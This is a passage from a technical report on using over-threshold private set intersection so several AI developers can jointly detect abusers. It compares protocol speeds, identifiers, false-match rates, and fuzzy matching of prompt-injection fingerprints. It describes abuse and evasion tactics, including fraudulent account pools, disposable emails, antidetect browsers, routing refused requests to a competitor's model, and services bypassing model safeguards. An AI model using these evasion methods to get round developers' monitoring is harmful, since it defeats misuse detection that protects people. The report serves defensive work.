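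But F would also receive the details of a customer who might be innocent, before B, C and D had compared their reasons. The output can reveal who holds an item, too. At t = 3, if three of the six developers collude and the output contains an item that none of them holds, they know that the other three all hold it. Guan and colleagues therefore require the threshold to be larger than the number of colluders, and the number of participants to be larger than the threshold and the number of colluders combined. With the same threshold, six developers could tolerate at most two colluders.

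Palanimurugan Vasanthakumari proposes another way to give everyone the full result. Each party encodes its list as a Bloom filter, a row of zeros and ones in which every item sets several positions to one. A cloud server uses the encrypted rows to find the positions that at least t parties have set. All parties must cooperate to decrypt the result, then test candidate IP addresses against it. Bloom filters sometimes report items that nobody entered, so some of the addresses may be false matches, which is a serious disadvantage if matches are used to accuse customers.

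### How fast the traceable protocols run

*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* reports these average times over ten trials with six participants and a threshold of three:

| Items per participant | Fast protocol | Slower protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.87 s | 20.55 s |
| 16,384 | 2.15 s | 76.22 s |
| 65,536 | 7.67 s | 298.64 s |
| 262,144 | 30.43 s | – |

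At 65,536 items, the slower protocol took 39 times as long as the faster one. The times cover only one leader. If all six developers led in turn, the faster protocol would need about three minutes for 262,144 items, and the slower one about half an hour for 65,536. Both would fit into an hourly schedule.

Running times should rise roughly in proportion to list length, so six runs on a million items should take about 12 minutes with the faster protocol and more than seven hours with the slower one.

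All participants ran on one cloud server with 80 virtual processor cores, over a local network with no cap on speed and no added delay. Six companies exchanging the same messages over the internet would wait longer, but they could make up some of the time by using their own computers and running several leaders' protocols at once.

### How slow the 2020 protocol is

Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues estimate a running time of about five hours for seven participants with a million items each and t = 3. They measured the search time for one bin and multiplied it by the number of bins, 75,639. The estimate excludes the time to create the shares.

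Creating shares takes much longer. At t = 3, creating a single share took 635 milliseconds when the participant and a key holder were in the same data centre, and 970 milliseconds when one was on the US east coast and the other in central Europe. At the faster rate, a participant that requested a million shares one after another would need more than seven days.

*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* reports a later test of the complete protocol, in which five participants with 16,384 items each needed about seven and a half hours. Creating the shares took more than 98% of that time, and finding the matches took less than seven minutes.

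The published speed-ups are hard to compare because they cover different steps. Arpaci and colleagues report that their protocol is between 33 and 23,066 times faster than the 2020 protocol, counting only the search for matches. In the test with five participants, the fast traceable protocol was about 15,000 times faster when the time to create the shares is included, and about 1,800 times faster for the search alone.

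### The test on Canadian network logs

The most realistic measurements come from Arpaci and colleagues, who collected a week of connection logs, from 1 to 8 November 2023, from 54 institutions in the CANARIE programme. The programme took in about 8 billion log entries a day, or 700 gigabytes compressed. The researchers turned the logs into hourly lists of outside IP addresses and ran the protocol on them at t = 3.

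The collector took 170 seconds for an average hour and 438 seconds for the slowest hour, when 40 institutions took part and the largest list had 220,011 addresses. Even the slowest run left more than 50 minutes before the next batch. The server had 80 processor cores, and no experiment used more than 14 gigabytes of memory.

These times don't include creating the shares or uploading data. In separate tests on artificial data, creating the shares took longer than finding the matches, so a complete run would take noticeably longer than the collector's part. Creating a participant's shares took about ten times as long with key holders as without them.

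No one has published a direct comparison between this protocol and the traceable ones. The Canadian results still give the collector design an advantage for a real trial, because it has handled large lists from dozens of organisations, while the traceable protocols have run only on artificial data with all participants on one machine.

### Estimates for six AI developers

Six developers would form far fewer groups of three than 40 institutions do, 20 instead of 9,880. The time for the slowest Canadian run can therefore be scaled to six developers with a million items each:

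438 s × (20 × 1,000,000) / (9,880 × 220,011) ≈ 4 s.

This estimate is for the same 80-core server and covers only the collector's work. Scaling from the average run gives almost the same result. On an ordinary eight-core computer, the search might take 40 seconds, which is still short enough for hourly runs.

The upload can also be estimated. With 20 tables, three million bins per table and 8 bytes per share, each developer would send

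20 × 3,000,000 × 8 bytes = 480 megabytes.

Sending the tables takes about 40 seconds over a 100 Mbit/s connection. They are 120 times larger than a plain list of a million IPv4 addresses, which would take up 4 megabytes, but their size is no obstacle for companies that run data centres.

The group could also grow or change its threshold without much difficulty. With twelve developers holding a million items each, the collector would need about 44 seconds. Raising the threshold from three to four in a group of six would increase the work by about a third.

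Large groups have less freedom in choosing a threshold. With 33 participants, raising the threshold from three to five would make an average Canadian run take about 120 times as long, for a total of almost six hours. Other designs may suit such cases better. *EoTMP* (2025) reports 0.6 seconds for 45 participants and a threshold of 40, though with only 256 items each.

### What key holders would add to the cost

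Key holders make the estimates less certain. Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues measured about 13 kilobits of traffic for each share at t = 3. In the collusion-safe deployment each developer requests 40 shares for every item. If the requests are as large as in 2020, the amounts of data would be roughly as follows:

| Estimate per developer, t = 3 | 10,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the collector without key holders | 4.8 MB | 480 MB |
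| Upload to the collector with key holders | 150 MB | 15 GB |
| Traffic with one key holder | 660 MB | 66 GB |

The uploads grow because the 2020 protocol uses numbers of at least 2,048 bits for its shares, while Arpaci and colleagues used 61-bit numbers in their tests. Larger numbers would also slow the collector. The extra data and computation would be modest for lists of 10,000 suspects but a serious burden for lists of a million, especially with six key holders.

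The computing time is harder to predict because the two sets of measurements are not very consistent. A processor core can compute a keyed hash in a microsecond or two, so without key holders a developer should need only seconds to create 400,000 shares, or at most about a minute if it takes ten times as long. At the speed measured in 2020, the same number of shares would take one core almost three days, or 80 cores about 53 minutes.

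Part of the difference may come from the 2020 code, which handled one item at a time on small rented machines. But Arpaci and colleagues timed a single participant, and a key holder must answer requests from all six participants. Before choosing this deployment, the developers should test it with each key holder running on a different company's servers. Until then, planning for short lists would be sensible.

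### A trusted third party or secure hardware

Using a trusted third party would be much faster than any of these protocols. The developers would send it their lists, and it would count how often each item occurs, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds for six million entries. Vos and colleagues call this approach extremely efficient, but the third party sees every list, as CANARIE does now.

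For six developers, speed is a weak reason to use a trusted third party. The non-interactive deployment adds a few seconds of searching, some time to create shares and an upload of at most a few hundred megabytes, and the collector can't read the lists unless it obtains the developers' key.

Secure hardware is a compromise between the two. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the computer's operator can't read the data inside. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, showing which program is running. The messaging app Signal uses this technology to find which of a user's contacts have Signal accounts. Developers could send encrypted lists to a program running in such an environment. The program would count how many developers hold each item and release only the items whose counts are above the threshold. This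 would be almost as fast as using a trusted third party.

The developers would then have to trust the hardware, whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data. They extracted secret keys from protected programs on Intel and AMD servers, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Shortly before, a team led by researchers at KU Leuven had attacked servers with older memory using a device that cost about $50.

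Both attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD exclude attackers with such access from these products' threat models. The collector's own staff may have that access. If they broke the hardware's protections, they could read every developer's list without help from anyone else.

Secure hardware would work better as a second layer. The collector could run the non-interactive protocol inside it, so that the hardware holds only tables of shares. An attacker would then have to break the hardware and also obtain the key from a developer. The search takes only seconds, so it would still be practical if the hardware made it several times slower.

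## Which account identifiers would produce useful matches

Six developers could search lists of a million items in seconds, so the system's value depends mainly on which items they put in those lists. The obvious candidates are account identifiers, the details that link an account to a person, payment card or internet connection.

### Why the rule for universities does not carry over

The Canadian programme treats an outside address as malicious if it contacts at least three institutions. *Soteria* (Zabarah, Naman and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule on six days of connection logs from 52 institutions. The logs contained more than 12 million outside addresses, of which 2.7 million had contacted more than one institution. The researchers manually checked the logs for a random sample of 387 addresses that had contacted three or more institutions, and found that 369 (95%) belonged to attackers.

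The 95% recall rate that Arpaci and colleagues cite comes from a different test. After the manual check, Zabarah and colleagues labelled every address that reached three institutions as an attacker. They then tested how well a simple statistical model could predict which addresses would do so within 24 hours. The model found more than 95% of them and raised false alarms on fewer than 15% of the rest. Neither test measured what share of all attacks the counting rule catches. An attacker who uses several addresses can keep each one below the threshold, a problem the researchers left for later work.

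It was fairly common for outside addresses to contact several institutions. The rule worked because innocent computers rarely had a reason to do so, but many people have accounts with several AI services for innocent reasons.

### What happens to the innocent majority

Suppose 10 million innocent people each have accounts with exactly three of the six developers, 10,000 abusers each have accounts with four, and each person uses one email address for all their accounts. If the developers matched their complete customer lists at t = 3, they would find all 10,010,000 people, of whom only about 0.1% would be abusers.

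Now suppose they enter only accounts they have flagged. As in the earlier examples, each developer flags half of the abusers it hosts and, by mistake, one in 1,000 innocent customers. An abuser matches if at least three of the four developers flag the account, which has a probability of

4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31%.

The run therefore finds 3,125 abusers. An innocent person matches only if all three developers make the same mistake, and the expected number of such people is

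10,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.01.

This result looks almost perfect because it assumes the developers make their mistakes independently. If one in 10,000 innocent people instead did something that every developer flags, such as testing safeguards for a research project, there would be 1,000 more innocent matches.

| What the developers enter | Innocent people matched | Abusers matched | Abusers as a share of matches |
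|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged accounts, independent mistakes | 0.01 | 3,125 | Almost 100% |
| Flagged accounts, some shared mistakes | 1,000 | 3,125 | 76% |

Even with shared mistakes, a match is much better evidence than a single flag. In this example, the developers between them flag 9,375 of the abusers and about 31,000 innocent people, so only 23% of the people with at least one flag are abusers. Requiring a match raises that share to 76% but misses two thirds of the flagged abusers.

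According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban an account because someone created it from an unsupported location. An ordinary person in a country that several American developers exclude could be banned by each of them. The match would be correct but poor evidence of fraud or hacking, so developers would have to leave such bans out unless they had another reason for suspicion.

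### How long the lists would be

Published counts of banned accounts give a rough upper limit for list sizes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

The 2026 figure works out at about 63,000 bans a day. A list with one email address for every account banned in the past 30 days would contain about 1.9 million items. If no other developer had a longer list, a run without key holders would take the collector about eight seconds, and each developer would upload roughly 900 megabytes. In a run with key holders, each developer might have to exchange about 125 gigabytes with each key holder, which is too much for an hourly run.

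Lists of carefully investigated accounts would be far shorter. Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned over a year. Lists of a few thousand items would suit the collusion-safe deployment well. Threshold matching is most useful for accounts that a developer suspects but hasn't banned, and these do not appear in any of these counts.

The lists would also need regular corrections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. This is not the error rate for all bans, because most banned users did not appeal. A developer that reinstates a customer should remove the customer's details from its list before the next run.

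### Comparing the identifiers

A good identifier is hard for abusers to replace and not shared with innocent people. Abusers already replace most identifiers. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual cards (card numbers issued for temporary or limited use) and residential proxies, which send traffic through other people's home connections. Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers. A Russian-speaking criminal used antidetect browsers, which imitate many different devices, to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces.

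Anthropic does not report how often abusers reuse each identifier, so this comparison is a judgement based on how hard each one is to replace.

| Identifier | How abusers replace it | Who else may share it | What has to be standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Disposable mailboxes, at almost no cost | Usually nobody | Capitals, dots and tags |
| Phone number | Rented or foreign numbers, at some cost | A later owner of the number | Country code and spacing |
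| Payment fingerprint | Virtual or stolen cards, at some cost | Family, colleagues or the victim of a theft | The method of computing the code |
| IP address | Proxies and VPNs, at little cost | One household or thousands of strangers | The length of the IPv6 prefix |
| Device fingerprint | Antidetect browsers, at little cost | Owners of similar devices | The software that computes it |

Payment fingerprints look the most promising, followed by phone numbers. Email addresses are easy to match but also the easiest to replace.

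Sharing matters because a developer may flag an identifier on account of any one of the people behind it. Suppose n innocent customers of each developer use the same IP address, and each developer wrongly flags one customer in 1,000. The address then ends up on a given developer's list with a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With six developers and a threshold of three, the chance of an accidental match rises steeply with n:

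| Innocent customers per developer behind one address | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

Raising the threshold to five would still leave a 29% chance of a match for an address with 1,000 customers per developer. The developers should therefore exclude the addresses of VPN services, mobile networks and large offices before the run. Anthropic found a commercial VPN exit that two related Chinese surveillance operations both used, but its investigators could compare it with everything else they knew about the accounts, which a collector that sees only shares can't do.

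### Writing the same identifier the same way

The protocol finds only exact matches, so the developers must agree on how to write each identifier. Jane.Doe+test@googlemail.com and janedoe@gmail.com reach the same mailbox, because Gmail ignores dots and anything after a plus sign. Without a common rule, the two addresses would produce unrelated shares. Gmail's rule should apply only to Gmail addresses, because another provider may give jane.doe and janedoe to different people.

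Phone numbers are simpler because everyone can use the international format, in which 020 7946 0123 becomes +442079460123. A household with IPv6 usually receives a block of addresses, and its devices keep switching between them. Developers could enter just the first 64 of an address's 128 bits, which identify the block in most home networks.

Developers may need their payment processors' help to match payment fingerprints. If a processor computes fingerprints separately for each merchant, the same card has a different fingerprint at every developer, and reformatting can't make them match. The card industry has an identifier, the Payment Account Reference, that stays the same across merchants, but a developer can use it only if its processor passes it on.

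Device fingerprints are even harder to match. Each developer would have to collect the same browser properties with the same software, and a routine browser update could change the fingerprint. Device fingerprints are best left out of a first trial.

Each developer also has to remove duplicates from its list. If 500 suspicious accounts at one developer use the same card, the card appears on that developer's list once, and the protocol counts the developer as one holder. The developer therefore has to record the number of accounts separately and share it after a match.

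### What the distillation campaigns left behind

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 are a useful test because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the Chinese laboratories behind them, spread more than 16 million exchanges with Claude over about 24,000 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges.

The accounts used in a later campaign stood out even less. In the September report, Anthropic writes that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 accounts. The accounts averaged about 56 requests each, or fewer than six a day, which an ordinary customer could easily send.

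Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. It also reported that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. If the DeepSeek accounts' cards had also paid for accounts at two other developers, and all three developers had flagged the cards, a run at t = 3 would have found them. But Anthropic does not say which identifiers its partners saw, so the case shows that the same actors used more than one platform, but not that they used the same card or address on each.

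Even a correct match might identify a reseller rather than the laboratory using the account. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of accounts, Alibaba switched to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Matching a payment card from that pool would lead several developers to the same reseller, but not to a particular laboratory. The match would still help them close the reseller's accounts.

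The requests may be more distinctive than the accounts that send them. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, but exact matching of prompt fingerprints would miss many of these variations.

### Other abusers who used several services

Other reports confirm that abusers work across services and keep replacing their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated pipelines that register accounts, exploit free trials and cycle through accounts to get around usage limits. In another report, Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent AI model, ran on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed.

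The September report has the most detail on individual cases. In each case, several developers might have held some of the same data, although Anthropic does not confirm that they did.

| Case | Other developers involved | What they might have had in common | Why a match could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of fake dating apps | Several | The operator's proxy address | The other services may have seen nothing suspicious |
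| Political campaign in Kenya | OpenAI | The operator's email address or phone number | Only two developers are known |
| Zhipu's attack on models' hacking skills | One other US developer | Cards or addresses from a reseller | Only two developers are known |
| MiniMax's hidden resale service | OpenAI | The shell company's payment details | Only two developers are known |
| Platform for virus researchers | At least one competitor | The platform's servers or cards | The competitor may have allowed the requests |
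| Theft of an AI vendor's keys | Several | The vendor's own account details | The match would point to the victim |

Using several services is not enough to produce a match, as the dating apps show. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio also used another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers and an image model to make profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and a request for a portrait would look even more harmless. If the other providers flagged nothing, they would have had no indicators to enter, and the studio's proxy address would have stayed below the threshold.

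Matching would have been even harder for the platform for virus researchers, because when Claude would refuse a request, the developers sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic could flag the platform because of the blocked requests, while the competitor might see only scientific questions that its own rules allowed. Anthropic didn't need a match in this case because it had enough evidence to share its findings directly with the affected laboratories.

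In the Kenyan case, too, ordinary sharing worked because one company already knew what it was looking for. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing political posts in batches of 50. A protocol run at t = 3 would have found nothing unless a third developer had flagged the same person.

The stolen keys are the most dangerous case for automatic enforcement. A criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its access keys for several providers, then used the keys for further attacks. Each provider would have seen malicious requests from the vendor's account and might have flagged the vendor's email address and card. Three developers would then have correctly agreed that the same customer's accounts were being used in attacks, although the customer was a victim. The match would justify warning the vendor and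 replacing its keys, but not banning it.

### How evasion changes what the developers catch

An abuser who uses a new email address, card and connection for every account will never match, whatever the threshold. Partial evasion also works surprisingly well. Suppose an abuser has one account at each of four developers, which each flag it with a probability of 50%. At each developer, the abuser either uses a regular card or takes a new one. The chance that the regular card matches is as follows:

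| How often the abuser uses the regular card | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 69% | 31% |
| Half the time | 26% | 5% |
| One time in five | 5% | 0.4% |

This is harder for large operations, because they need many accounts and each new card takes money or effort. If an abuser pays for five accounts with the same card at each of the four developers, and each account has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, each developer has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of the five. The chance of a match at t = 3 rises from 31% with one account per developer to more than 99%. Threshold matching is therefore better suited to detecting account farms than to detecting a careful individual with a single account at each service.

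### How long an item should stay on the list

The time window that works for network attacks is too short for most account identifiers. Zabarah and colleagues found that attackers contacted 70% of their targets within 24 hours. Their system detected an attack after about 20% of its duration with one-hour windows, compared with 75% to 85% with twelve-hour windows. But the system kept a record of every institution an address had contacted since first appearing, so it didn't lose earlier contacts when the windows were short.

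AI developers could copy this by running the protocol often and keeping each item on their lists for longer. If an abuser moves to another developer every ten days, the first developer must keep the card on its list for at least 20 days for three developers to hold it at the same time. Keeping items for 90 days would allow for delays in detection.

Mistakes also accumulate over longer windows. If mistakes are rare and independent, a window ten times as long makes it ten times as likely that a given developer has flagged a particular innocent person, and about 1,000 times as likely that three developers have all flagged that person. IP addresses need much shorter windows than cards, perhaps a day or two, because a residential proxy's address may belong to an uninvolved family.

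Even with a long window, abusers can avoid a match by changing identities. After Anthropic banned the virus researchers' platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The old identifiers might still have exposed accounts at other developers, but not the operator's new accounts at Anthropic.

### Choosing a threshold for each identifier

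Half of the cases in the table have only two known developers, which is an argument for t = 2. With payment fingerprints, a match between two developers might justify a closer look, since few innocent people share a card. But at t = 2, any developer can test its rivals' lists without an accomplice. For IP addresses, developers would need to set a higher threshold and exclude shared addresses.

Before choosing a threshold, the developers could run one trial at t = 2 with the payment fingerprints of accounts they have already banned for serious abuse. Each row of zeros and ones that the collector receives would show how many companies had banned accounts with the same card. If hardly any cards appeared at three companies, the developers would know that an hourly system at t = 3 was not worth building for cards.

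## Matching prompts that are similar but not identical

Even if few payment cards matched, developers could look for prompts that several of them have flagged. The simplest prompt fingerprint is a hash of the whole text, which works when people copy a jailbreak word for word from a forum, or when a script sends the same fixed instructions with every request. If only the question after the instructions changes, a developer can hash the instructions separately.

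Changing a single word in a prompt produces a completely different hash. If B has flagged a 200-word jailbreak and C has flagged the same text with "earlier" in place of "previous", over-threshold PSI doesn't find a match.

### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

In September 2025, three Microsoft researchers published a method for comparing similar prompts without sharing the text. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, consider a company with several AI services, such as an office assistant and a consumer chatbot, whose privacy rules forbid them to exchange users' prompts. When one service detects a prompt injection, a prompt meant to override a model's instructions or safeguards, it makes a fingerprint in four steps:

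1. It replaces personal data with placeholders. A request to transfer $5,000 from John Smith's account keeps its structure but loses the name, the amount and the account number.
2. An embedding model converts the remaining text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the main tests. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The service reduces each number to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 if it isn't.
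4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more noise. At α = 2, the setting in most tests, the probability is 12%, so about 92 of the 768 bits change.

The service then broadcasts the fingerprint to the company's other services. They fingerprint their own logged prompts the same way and count the bits that differ (the Hamming distance). Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, so a much lower count suggests related prompts. In one test, the best cut-off was 276. The other services report only how many matches they found.

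BinaryShield has no threshold for the number of holders, so every service receives a prompt's fingerprint as soon as one of them flags it. That suits services with a common owner, but competing developers would be sending each other a fingerprint of every prompt they flagged.

### How well the fingerprints worked

Gill and colleagues had no public collection of related attacks on different services, so they used GPT-4o to make variants of known attacks. It replaced one to 20 words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole prompt. Half of the test pairs were an attack and its variant, and the other half were two unrelated harmless prompts.

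The researchers compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method that gives similar codes to texts with similar wording. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and has a maximum of 1. Both methods scored almost 1 when up to ten words were changed. On paraphrases, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash scored 0.77.

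In a test at the scale of a large company, the researchers mixed the attacks into a log of 100,000 entries, mostly real chatbot conversations. The closest fingerprint belonged to the right attack in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for full embeddings without noise. The right attack was among the five closest in 92.9% of searches. Looking up 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds instead of 14.52, a 38-fold speedup.

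More noise quickly made the fingerprints less useful, as a test with 50,000 entries showed:

| α | Bits flipped | Right attack ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% |
| Full embeddings, no noise | – | 86% |

The F1 score of 0.94 looks less impressive for a large log. It combines a precision of 92% with a recall of 95%, which means that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At the same cut-off, a search through 100,000 unrelated prompts would return roughly 8,000 false matches. Ranking the results avoids this problem, but some prompt always ranks first, even when the log contains no related attack.

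### Why these fingerprints cannot go straight into over-threshold PSI

Suppose B and C have flagged exactly the same prompt and each makes a BinaryShield fingerprint of it at α = 2. A given bit differs if one developer flips it and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 21%. The two fingerprints therefore differ in about 161 of their 768 bits, and the chance that they match exactly is less than one in 10^78. BinaryShield would easily recognise the pair as similar, but over-threshold PSI would treat them as two unrelated items.

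The developers could leave out the random flips, because the protocol already hides items below the threshold. Identical prompts would then have identical fingerprints, but a plain hash could match those too. The protocol would still miss a variant whose fingerprint differed in even one of the 768 bits.

### Turning similarity into equality

Locality-sensitive hashing gets round this by computing several short codes from each item, so that similar items probably have at least one code in common. For fingerprints made of bits, the developers can agree on a few random positions and use the bits there as a code. Here is an example with eight-bit fingerprints:

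| Developer | Fingerprint | Code from bits 1, 4 and 6 | Code from bits 2, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10110100 | 111 | 000 |
| C | 10110110 | 111 | 001 |
| D | 11110100 | 111 | 100 |

All three fingerprints differ, but their first code is the same. If each developer enters each code as a separate item labelled with its position, over-threshold PSI at t = 3 finds the match.

Longer codes reduce accidental matches but are more likely to include a bit that differs. More codes per prompt give similar prompts more chances to match. If three fingerprints all agree on a share a of their bits, and the developers use L codes of k bits each, the chance of at least one match is about

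1 − (1 − a^k)^L.

Suppose three developers hold variants of one prompt, and each pair of fingerprints differs in 10% of the bits. Whenever the three disagree on a bit, one differs from the other two, so the bit counts as a difference in two of the three pairs. The three therefore disagree on 3 × 10% / 2 = 15% of bits and agree on 85%. Unrelated fingerprints, treated as random bits, all agree on only 25%. Six developers with 10,000 prompts each would get these results at t = 3:

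| Bits per code | Codes per prompt | Chance of finding the variants | Expected false matches per run | Items per developer (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 79% | 93,000 | 200,000 |
| 24 | 20 | 34% | 1.4 | 200,000 |
| 24 | 100 | 87% | 7 | 1,000,000 |
| 32 | 100 | 42% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 32 | 500 | 94% | 0.0005 | 5,000,000 |

The last row looks best, but each prompt takes up 500 list entries, and the collector's work grows in proportion to M. Without key holders, a list of five million items would still be manageable. There would be more false matches than the table shows, because the fingerprints of prompts on similar subjects share more bits than random fingerprints do.

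Developers could also ignore any prompt with only one matching code. *Distance-Aware Private Set Intersection* (2021) describes a similar rule that Uzun and colleagues used for biometric data, where several samples from two records must agree. With 100 codes of 24 bits, requiring two matching codes would remove nearly all false matches but lower the chance of finding the variants from 87% to 60%.

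Paraphrases are much harder to match. If both fingerprints contain noise, BinaryShield's cut-off of 276 means that about a quarter of the original bits differ. Three prompts that far apart would have only a 0.1% chance of matching with 100 codes of 24 bits. The developers would need about 55,000 codes per prompt to match half of such groups.

### Comparing the words directly

The developers can match lightly edited prompts without embeddings. *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (Adir, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combines MinHash, another form of locality-sensitive hashing, with ordinary two-party PSI to match customer records despite misspelt names and addresses.

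MinHash cuts a text into overlapping pieces, hashes each piece and keeps the lowest value. The chance that two texts have the same lowest value equals the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. In the researchers' example, "Sunset Blvd, Los Angeles" and the misspelling "Sunet Blvd, Los Angeles" share 15 of 22 pieces, or 68%. Each code combines four such values, computed with different hash functions. With 25 codes per address, the two have a 99.8% chance of sharing at least one. Comparing two lists of about a million records took between 11 and 45 minutes, depending on the network.

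The same method would work well for a prompt with one word changed. Suppose B, C and D hold copies of a 100-word prompt, each with a different word replaced. If they split the text into overlapping three-word phrases, all three copies share 89 of the 107 distinct phrases. With ten values in each code to keep accidental matches rare, 25 codes per prompt would find the match almost 99% of the time. A list of 10,000 prompts would become 250,000 items.

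MinHash fails on paraphrases, which may share no three-word phrase with the original. It is still the better choice for a first trial because it catches light edits with far fewer items than the bit codes need.

A false match also does more harm here than in an ordinary search. Adir and colleagues point out that it can reveal a record the other party doesn't have. At t = 3, a false match would lead three developers to start an exchange about unrelated prompts.

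### What fuzzy PSI can do so far

In fuzzy PSI, the protocol itself lets one party learn which of the other's items lie within a chosen distance of its own, so the developers wouldn't need to turn each prompt into many codes.

Most fast protocols require the items to be well spread out. *Efficient Fuzzy PSI under One-Sided Assumptions* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of possible items into cells and requires that, for at least one party, no cell contains two items. The protocols must also handle up to 2^d neighbouring cells, where d is the number of dimensions. This is practical for map coordinates, but with 768 dimensions there could be more than 10^231 cells.

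Attack prompts are also clustered, since many are variants of the same few templates. Singh, Jia and Kate (2026), in *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for Real-World Datasets*, found that real data sets break the usual assumptions about spacing, and proposed a weaker assumption. Paik and Seo (2026), in *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection under Density-Bounded Assumptions*, allow limited clustering and can handle many dimensions. But they measure distance by the largest difference in any single dimension, which for fingerprints made of bits is 1 whether one bit differs or 300 do.

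Blass and Noubir, in *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, count differing bits, as BinaryShield does, and make no assumptions about spacing, but one party has to test every pair of items. With 1,024 items of 32 bits on each side and a cut-off of 16 differing bits, a run took almost six hours on one processor, or 26 minutes on a machine with 192 threads. If the running time follows their formula, comparing two lists of 10,000 BinaryShield fingerprints would take one processor about 26 years.

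All four protocols are for two parties, and none has a threshold for the number of holders. Running them between every pair of six developers would reveal the overlaps that a threshold of three is supposed to hide.

Extending fuzzy PSI to a threshold also requires defining when similar prompts count as the same prompt. Suppose the cut-off is 100 bits, B's prompt differs from C's in 80 bits, and C's differs from D's in another 80. B's and D's prompts could then differ in 160 bits, in which case C's prompt would match both of the others, but B's and D's would match only C's. The developers would have to decide whether this counts as one prompt with three holders. Exact matching avoids this problem because if B's item equals C's and C's equals D's, all three are equal.

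*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) describes a protocol that gives close items the same identifier and then runs ordinary PSI on the identifiers. A version for many parties would be useful because over-threshold PSI could take such identifiers as input. But in this protocol two parties create the identifiers jointly, and the identifier B and C get may not match the one C and D get.

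Record linkage, which finds entries about the same person in different databases, has methods for several parties. *Multi-Party Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage using Bloom Filters* (Vatsalan and Christen, 2016) describes how to find similar records that every party holds. *Incremental Clustering Techniques for Multi-Party Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2019) describes how to find those that only some of the parties hold, which is closer to what developers need. It relies on a linkage unit, a separate party that groups similar encoded records. To form the groups, the linkage unit has to see similarities even between just two developers' records, which over-threshold PSI hides from the collector.

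### What a fingerprint reveals about its prompt

A full embedding can reveal much of the original text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. The attack embeds each guess, compares the result with the target embedding and tries again, up to five times. On prompts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with an OpenAI model, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

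*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that works on different embedding models without training a new model for each one. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the messages.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that rounding the numbers in an embedding sharply reduced the amount of text an attack recovered, while searches worked as well as before. An attacker could respond by training on rounded embeddings. BinaryShield rounds much more heavily, to a single bit per number, and adds noise, but Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct the prompts.

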